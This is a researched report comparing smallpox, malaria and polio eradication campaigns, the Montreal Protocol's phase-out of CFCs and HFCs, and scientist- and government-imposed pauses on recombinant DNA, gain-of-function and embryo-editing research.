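WHO originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in each country. But a 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated, and there were still over 1,700 cases there that year. Nearly all were among the few people vaccinators had missed. William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had found a better method, which became known as surveillance and containment. Clinics reported every case each week, and a team went to each outbreak, isolated the patients, vaccinated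 people nearby and searched for further cases. The method suited smallpox because the disease spread fairly slowly. Where nobody was immune, each patient infected an estimated 3.5 to 6 others.

In India, reports from clinics passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. From 1973 the campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. Early searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. Workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash, because 8- to 12-year-olds usually knew who was ill. Later, the campaign also offered rewards for reporting an outbreak. India had its last case just over 18 months after the first search.

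Some teams also used force. Cohen quotes an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh and recalled chasing people and breaking down their doors to vaccinate them. Force was controversial even then, but it could work for a vaccine that people needed only once. It would have suited malaria much less well, because spray teams needed people to let them back into their homes year after year.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, less than ten months after the ten-year deadline. Independent commissions then checked for hidden cases, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

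### What eradicating smallpox cost and saved

*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history that Henderson co-wrote, puts international spending at $98 million between 1967 and 1979, about twice the forecast. The affected countries spent roughly another $200 million. The total was about an eighth of what the malaria campaign had cost.

The same chapter estimates that smallpox cost the world more than $1.35 billion in 1967 alone, over four times the cost of the whole campaign. About $1 billion of this was the lost output of people who died, a figure extrapolated from rough calculations for India. The American figures are firmer. In 1968 the United States lost about $150 million to vaccination, its side effects and border checks, so American savings alone would have paid for the worldwide campaign in two years. By one estimate, the United States recovers everything it contributed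 to the campaign every 26 days.

### Polio and its missed deadlines

The campaign to eradicate polio has missed every deadline, starting with its first in 2000, but its backers have not given up. Henderson called the 1988 decision to launch it emotional, because it had no plan or budget. The campaign has still cut the number of children polio paralyses by 99 percent, according to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*, but the last 1 percent has been the hardest to eliminate.

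In 2024 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, postponed its deadlines again. It aims to certify the eradication of wild polio by the end of 2027 and hopes to eliminate the main vaccine-derived strain by the end of 2029 (GPEI, 2024). That strain exists because the oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it spreads among people who are not immune. The delay raised the budget from $4.8 billion for 2022–2026 to $6.9 billion for 2022–2029. In December 2025 GPEI repeated the 2027 target in *Shaping the path to a polio free world and beyond*.

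Wild polio still circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but cases there have risen in 2026. Afghanistan had 50 by early November (Herriman, 2026, *Polio*), and Pakistan had 11 by the end of that month (Khan, 2026, *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district*). The two countries had a combined 52 in all of 2025. Afghan officials attribute the rise in Afghanistan to refugees returning from Pakistan (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*).

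Pakistan now hopes to be polio-free by 2029–30. According to Abbasi (2026), in *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30*, it needs three years without the virus, so it would have to stop transmission by early 2027. By that standard, the world cannot meet the 2027 certification target.

### Whether smallpox was simply easier

Biology explains a great deal of the difference between the campaigns.

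| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Between people; no animals carry it | Through mosquitoes | Between people |
| Infections without symptoms | Rare, and not contagious | Common, and mosquitoes can spread them | Most infections, and contagious |
| Immunity after infection | Usually lifelong | Partial, and fades | Long-lasting, but only against the same type |
| Main tool | One dose of a vaccine that tolerates heat | Spraying once or twice a year for years | Several doses of a vaccine that needs refrigeration |
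| Main biological obstacle to that tool | None comparable | Mosquitoes become resistant | The vaccine virus can cause new outbreaks |

Eradication depended on smallpox having no animal reservoir. If animals had carried the virus, they could have reinfected people after the last human case. Yellow fever does have an animal reservoir, so nobody expects to eradicate it. In 1967 the campaign's scientists were not certain that smallpox had no such reservoir, and they had to rule one out. They also checked that monkeypox, a related disease that people can catch from animals, was not a serious threat to the campaign.

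But smallpox had always had these advantages, and it survived seven years of an official eradication programme before 1967, even though a good freeze-dried vaccine already existed. Biology made eradication possible, but it cannot explain why progress sped up so much after 1967.

### Whether the smallpox campaign corrected its mistakes better

Henderson attributes the smallpox campaign's success to lessons from malaria's failure. Its staff set broad goals and let countries choose their own methods. They measured success by the number of cases, while earlier smallpox programmes had mainly counted vaccinations. They also kept doing research, although senior WHO officials thought the campaign needed only better management. The changes in Indian surveillance and the tests of vaccine quality support Henderson's account. China's elimination of malaria from most of its territory also offers some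 support, because China used its own strategy, which was based on careful searches for cases and partly defied WHO's instructions.

However, most published accounts come from senior American and European staff, who had an interest in crediting good management. Money and staff also increased in 1967. Before then, WHO had at most six medical officers working specifically on smallpox, and it later had more than 100 staff. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with reliable vaccine before they had set up surveillance and containment, so that method was not necessary everywhere.

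Smallpox campaign managers could also soon see whether a method was working, because almost every infection produced a rash that a child could recognise. Polio, by contrast, can circulate for a long time without paralysing anyone. In the 1950s and 1960s, a WHO campaign against yaws, a bacterial skin disease, had a cheap cure in a single injection of penicillin. But the campaign went ten years without surveillance, and blood tests then revealed far more hidden infections than anyone had expected. Better surveillance would have exposed these infections sooner, but it would not have made yaws easy to eradicate.

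The polio campaign is the strongest evidence that learning from mistakes is not enough. It adopted many of the methods that worked against smallpox and has had far more money, but it is still unfinished after 38 years. Better malaria surveillance might have contained Sri Lanka's 1967 outbreak and preserved more of the gains elsewhere, but it could hardly have eradicated the disease worldwide, because nobody had a method that worked in tropical Africa.

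## CFCs: a ban that forced industry to find substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They also destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, although several industries still had no replacement. By 1996, rich countries had almost completely stopped making them. The treaty let governments revise their plan as the evidence changed, whereas the malaria campaign had followed a fixed one.

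### How CFCs destroy ozone

The American chemist Thomas Midgley developed CFCs in 1928 to replace the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out what eventually happens to them. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

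Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone. A second reaction then frees the chlorine to react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Chlorine from CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries, according to NASA, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using CFCs.

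Molina and Rowland had predicted a loss of ozone, but nobody had yet measured any. Estimates of the eventual loss also kept changing as chemists learned more about the reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

### Spray cans first

More than half of the CFCs used in the early 1970s went into spray cans. Many Americans stopped buying the cans before any law restricted them, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Manufacturers switched easily to pumps or to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were flammable but cheaper. The European Community, home to several large CFC producers, asked for a cut of only 30 percent.

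The bans held production down for only a few years. World production fell in the late 1970s, but demand for CFCs grew in refrigeration, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, and by the mid-1980s production was climbing back towards its earlier peak. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had promised to stop if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

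### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200. (A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level.) No model had predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

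The ozone hole formed over Antarctica because of the extreme cold. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps frigid air there in winter, which allows clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which begin destroying ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. Research aircraft collected the decisive evidence in August and September 1987, but scientists announced the results about two weeks after governments signed the treaty.

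The negotiators had set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The hole must have added to public alarm, but Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to an international scientific assessment completed shortly before the talks. The assessment persuaded the main governments that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone losses even if the more cautious models were right.

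The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, while the European Community initially wanted little more than a freeze. The US government had strong reasons to act, since its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have gained more than $1.3 trillion. These figures depend heavily on the money value placed on lives saved far in the future, but even much lower values would have favoured a ban.

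On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the compromise, which called for a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later meetings went much further.

| Meeting | CFCs in rich countries | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998–99 | Freeze on halons, used to put out fires |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | Fund for poorer countries; two solvents added |
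| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes, and on the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 2007 | Already ended | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already ended | Cuts in HFCs, the later substitutes |

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont and other American producers had opposed further regulation for years, but in September 1986 they backed international limits. They feared that the United States would otherwise act alone, as it had with spray cans, and leave the market to European competitors. At this point DuPont supported only a limit on growth.

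On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Eleven days later an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The speed of the reversal suggests that the new evidence mattered, though by then there was also a treaty that would create a market for replacements.

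### Which came first, the substitutes or the agreement

In one popular account, DuPont supported the treaty because it had substitutes ready to sell. Some European officials suspected this at the time. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs were a cheap commodity with many producers, and the replacements would be more expensive and harder for small competitors to make. DuPont's earlier research had identified promising substitutes, including the refrigerant HFC-134a. In 1986 the company said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation created demand for them.

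HFC-134a was promising, but nobody had a commercial process for making it or complete evidence that it was safe, and refrigerators needed new lubricants to work with it. Parson found no sign that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough before it changed its position. After the treaty, rival producers shared the cost of toxicity tests, and the first commercial HFC-134a plants opened around the end of 1990. The economist Eugenie Dugoua later compared research on likely CFC substitutes with research on similar chemicals that the treaty did not affect. Patents and scientific papers on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987, while those on the other chemicals did not rise as much.

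The electronics industry gives even better evidence that the ban led to invention. Companies had insisted they could not clean circuit boards properly without a solvent called CFC-113. In early 1988 the telephone company AT&T endorsed a cleaner made from citrus peel. Others used water, and the Canadian company Northern Telecom changed its soldering so that many boards needed no cleaning at all, which saved money. None of these solutions depended on DuPont. The treaty's technology panel later estimated that other kinds of chemicals, different processes and less waste eliminated about four fifths of the CFC use that would otherwise have occurred, and that the related chemicals CFC producers were developing replaced only about a fifth.

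Whether substitutes or restrictions came first therefore depended on the use. For spray cans, cheap substitutes already existed, which made the early bans easy. For refrigerants and solvents, people knew enough in 1987 to think a 50 percent cut was achievable, but most of the substitutes were developed after the agreement. A complete ban in 1987 would probably have failed to win enough support. Governments could agree to one three years later because the first cuts had shown how much industry could do.

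A ban does not always produce a substitute. Rich countries stopped making halons in 1994, but airlines still use recycled halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft because they lack an effective alternative, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### How the treaty works

Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

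Expert panels provide the evidence for these decisions. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on the cost of replacing each chemical and whether the alternatives work. Parson considers the technology panel essential to the treaty's success. Many of its members were engineers from companies that used CFCs, and the prospect of a ban gave those companies a reason to share what they knew. The panel's reports showed that faster cuts were possible, governments adopted those cuts, and the new deadlines made companies look for further alternatives.

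The treaty also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Members stopped buying the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. The economist Scott Barrett considers this threat crucial, because it kept CFC production from moving to countries that had not signed. The threat grew stronger with each new member, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

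Poorer countries had ten more years to make the cuts, but China and India refused to join the treaty at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven poorer countries and seven others run the fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

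Money has recently become harder to raise. The technology panel's task force estimated in 2026 that poorer countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. In November, governments agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Only $360 million of that was new, and the rest was left over from earlier years.

### The illegal CFC-11

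By 2010 the ban on producing CFCs for most uses covered every country. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was again making CFC-11, which had been used mainly in insulating foam.

The researchers could tell because the atmosphere removes CFC-11 at a roughly known rate. If nobody emitted any, the total would fall by exactly the amount that sunlight destroys. Any smaller fall therefore reveals emissions:

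emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

The air contained about five million tonnes of CFC-11 and lost around 90,000 tonnes of it a year. But the total was falling by only 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been nearly 70,000 tonnes a year. Most of this came from old foam and refrigerators, which leak CFC-11 for decades. Those leaks should have been shrinking, yet annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012.

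Montzka's team suspected eastern Asia. A few weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather records to trace polluted air to its source. They attributed about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

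The Chinese government inspected foam makers and prosecuted offenders. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The offenders were private companies breaking Chinese law, so the government could act against them without admitting to a secret programme of its own, as a state caught cheating on a weapons treaty would have to.

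Illegal production had continued for about five years before anyone published the evidence, and researchers could trace only 40 to 60 percent of the increase using data from the stations. Large parts of the world still have no station near enough to locate such emissions. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments discussed building more stations in the global South in November 2026 but could not agree on the arrangements. They also could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports suggest.

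### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but the atmosphere is clearing slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen since 2000 by about a third of the amount needed to return to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

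The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

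In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world without any treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That is an upper limit on the damage the treaty prevented, because governments would surely have acted once the damage became obvious. But CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that a late ban would have been much less effective.

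An exemption in the treaty is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, or raw materials for other products such as plastics. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. Emissions have been higher than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from space could together delay full recovery by up to a decade. In November 2025, governments postponed a decision on feedstocks.

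### The substitutes and the climate

The first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

CFCs were even worse for the climate than HFCs. The most common one, CFC-12, causes more than 10,000 times as much warming as carbon dioxide, so replacing it with HFC-134a was an improvement. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050. HFCs became a serious problem because people were buying many more air conditioners, especially in hot countries that were growing richer.

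In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the treaty to cover HFCs. Rich countries must cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and most poorer ones by 80 percent by 2045. India and several other hot countries have until 2047 to make an 85 percent cut. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In July 2026, 25 members had not ratified it.

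American chemical companies supported the Kigali Amendment, and again had replacements to sell. This time the new refrigerants, called hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), were already on the market when governments agreed to the cuts. HFOs break down within weeks and cause very little warming. However, some turn into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water almost indefinitely, and European regulators have proposed restricting them too.

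## Genetic engineering: research pauses that scientists imposed on themselves

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Their colleagues complied, and most of the work resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists acted on their own and had almost no data on the danger, whereas the governments that later banned CFCs could point to a known chemical reaction. Biologists have since called for similar restraint over dangerous viruses, heritable changes to human embryos and mirror-image bacteria.

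### The experiments that raised the alarm

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a graduate student there, Janet Mertz, planned to copy the virus's genes by putting them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. That summer she described the plan while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter.

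*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that by June 1972 Mertz had found a very simple way to join pieces of DNA. She made molecules that might have let her become the first person to clone a gene, then destroyed them in a steriliser.

Nobody knew whether the danger was real, but laboratory habits gave some cause for concern. Many people working with viruses were biochemists who handled them like chemical reagents and had not learned microbiologists' precautions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. When Berg tested his staff, all had antibodies against SV40, though none fell ill. Some may have acquired the antibodies from early polio vaccines contaminated with the virus.

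Other scientists soon did what Berg's laboratory had given up. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Berg's colleague at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used Mertz's technique to join genes for antibiotic resistance and copy them in *E. coli*. Boyer announced the result at a conference that June, and worried participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then helped Cohen and Boyer clone genes from a frog. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee on the hazards.

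### The Berg letter

The committee published its request in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, so work like Morrow's could continue. It also asked the NIH to draw up rules and proposed an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

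The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. (The physicists of 1940 had withheld papers on fission, but they continued their experiments.) The moratorium was easy to observe because few laboratories could do the work, and Cohen and Boyer, who led the field, had signed the letter. It also left most research alone, and scientists knew they would reconsider it within months.

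### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who later described their problem as "concentric circles of ignorance". The scientists could not learn how dangerous the experiments were without taking the risk of doing some of them.

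The scientists at the Asilomar conference decided to begin with strict precautions and relax them as evidence came in. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or drinking |
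| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Some work with organisms that cause disease | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

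The best new idea to come out of the pause was to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. But scientists still knew hardly anything about how laboratory bacteria fared in the wild, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. The pause ended because most participants had agreed on precautions, even though the main safety question remained open.

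### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

The NIH released its guidelines in June 1976 and published them officially in July. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria with only about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

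Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. The NIH could enforce its rules anyway because it funded most of the work and could withdraw the money.

Evidence about the hazard came only after research had resumed. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved very poor at colonising the human gut. At the NIH, a team including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli*. In 1979 they reported that mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus. The NIH had begun to relax its guidelines by then, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

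The guidelines remain in force in revised form. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### What the pause cost

The seven-month pause made little difference to the field as a whole, but Berg's group lost out badly because of its earlier caution. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of gene cloning, while Mertz left recombinant DNA research altogether. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The patents eventually earned the two universities about $255 million. Berg still received a share of the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

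The guidelines probably hindered researchers more than the pause did. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the sample. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and announced in September that its bacteria had made human insulin.

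Commercial competition also tested whether researchers would obey the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the clones. Yi sees this breach as a reason to doubt that the rules controlled the technology effectively.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons, although the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its own weapons programme. The treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) uses this coincidence to compare restraint by scientists with restraint by states.

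They also left out the industry that genetic engineering would create. One participant later complained that the conference had barely addressed how business would affect universities and society. Several attendees already knew of Stanford's patent application.

The public had no say either. Mertz believed that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether to use a discovery. *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that the participants discussed how the research should proceed and hardly questioned whether it should. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did question that in 1976. Their city council halted the riskier experiments for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended going ahead with a few extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977. Some scientists had feared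 that giving the public a say would end the research, but in Cambridge it did not. Still, the narrow agenda at Asilomar probably helped 150 people reach agreement in four days.

### Later pauses compared

Later efforts differed from the 1974 moratorium in who imposed them and how long they lasted.

| Effort | What it stopped | Length | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Making the virus spread more easily between mammals | One year | Voluntary | Research resumed under new rules |
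| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years | Government withheld money | Review of each project |
| US restrictions since 2025 | Similar work on any pathogen | No end date | Government withholds money and can penalise researchers | Ban on federal funding |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No agreed end date | Scientific norms and national laws | Three known births |
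| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Creating them | No end date | Scientific norms, US funding ban | Nobody has made one |

### Risky research on viruses

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of the experiments hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would misuse the published results.

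On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups gave up little, since they had already finished the disputed experiments, and journals published both papers before the pause ended. The researchers resumed because they thought governments had had enough time to review the work and set conditions. They had always believed the benefits outweighed the risks, and the pause produced no evidence likely to change a critic's mind.

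The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. In one of them, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax. Officials stopped funding gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, if it was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The researchers who had to wait three years bore a much greater burden than those who paused in 2012.

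Scientists disagreed enormously about the danger. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory accidents to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll and got an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work. Fouchier answered that his laboratory had far better protection than the average one, and calculated that it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. A long analysis commissioned by the government could not settle the matter, partly because laboratories kept poor records of accidents. In December 2017 officials lifted the pause and set up a panel to review each project, which later allowed Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume.

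The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work. They stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

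A permanent ban followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist drugs, and recreating an extinct one. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. An independent body will review borderline projects. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have set up this system and issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

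The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it would require further action. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could help detect and treat disease. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter controls, but he thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. No new measurement of the risk prompted the suspension or the ban.

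### Heritable changes to human embryos

Gene editing in an embryo changes nearly every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm that pass genes to the next generation. CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in discouraging any attempt to make a gene-edited baby. That December the organisers of an international summit said such attempts would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

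In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* to protect them from HIV, although their parents had safer ways to avoid infecting them. Neither girl received the exact mutation that protects some people naturally, and the editing seems to have affected only some of the cells in at least one girl. Chinese guidelines forbade the procedure but carried no serious penalties. Several American scientists had known about He's plans, and some had objected privately, but the norm failed because nobody stopped him. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, a third child with edited genes had been born.

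In March 2019 Berg and 17 others proposed a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it, but many already had laws. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, though five of those allowed exceptions. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the federal drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

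This restraint has done little to hinder most researchers, because they can still edit embryos in the laboratory in some countries. Few families are much worse off either, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But companies now see a market. The American start-up Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. Cathy Tie's New York company Origin Genomics is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

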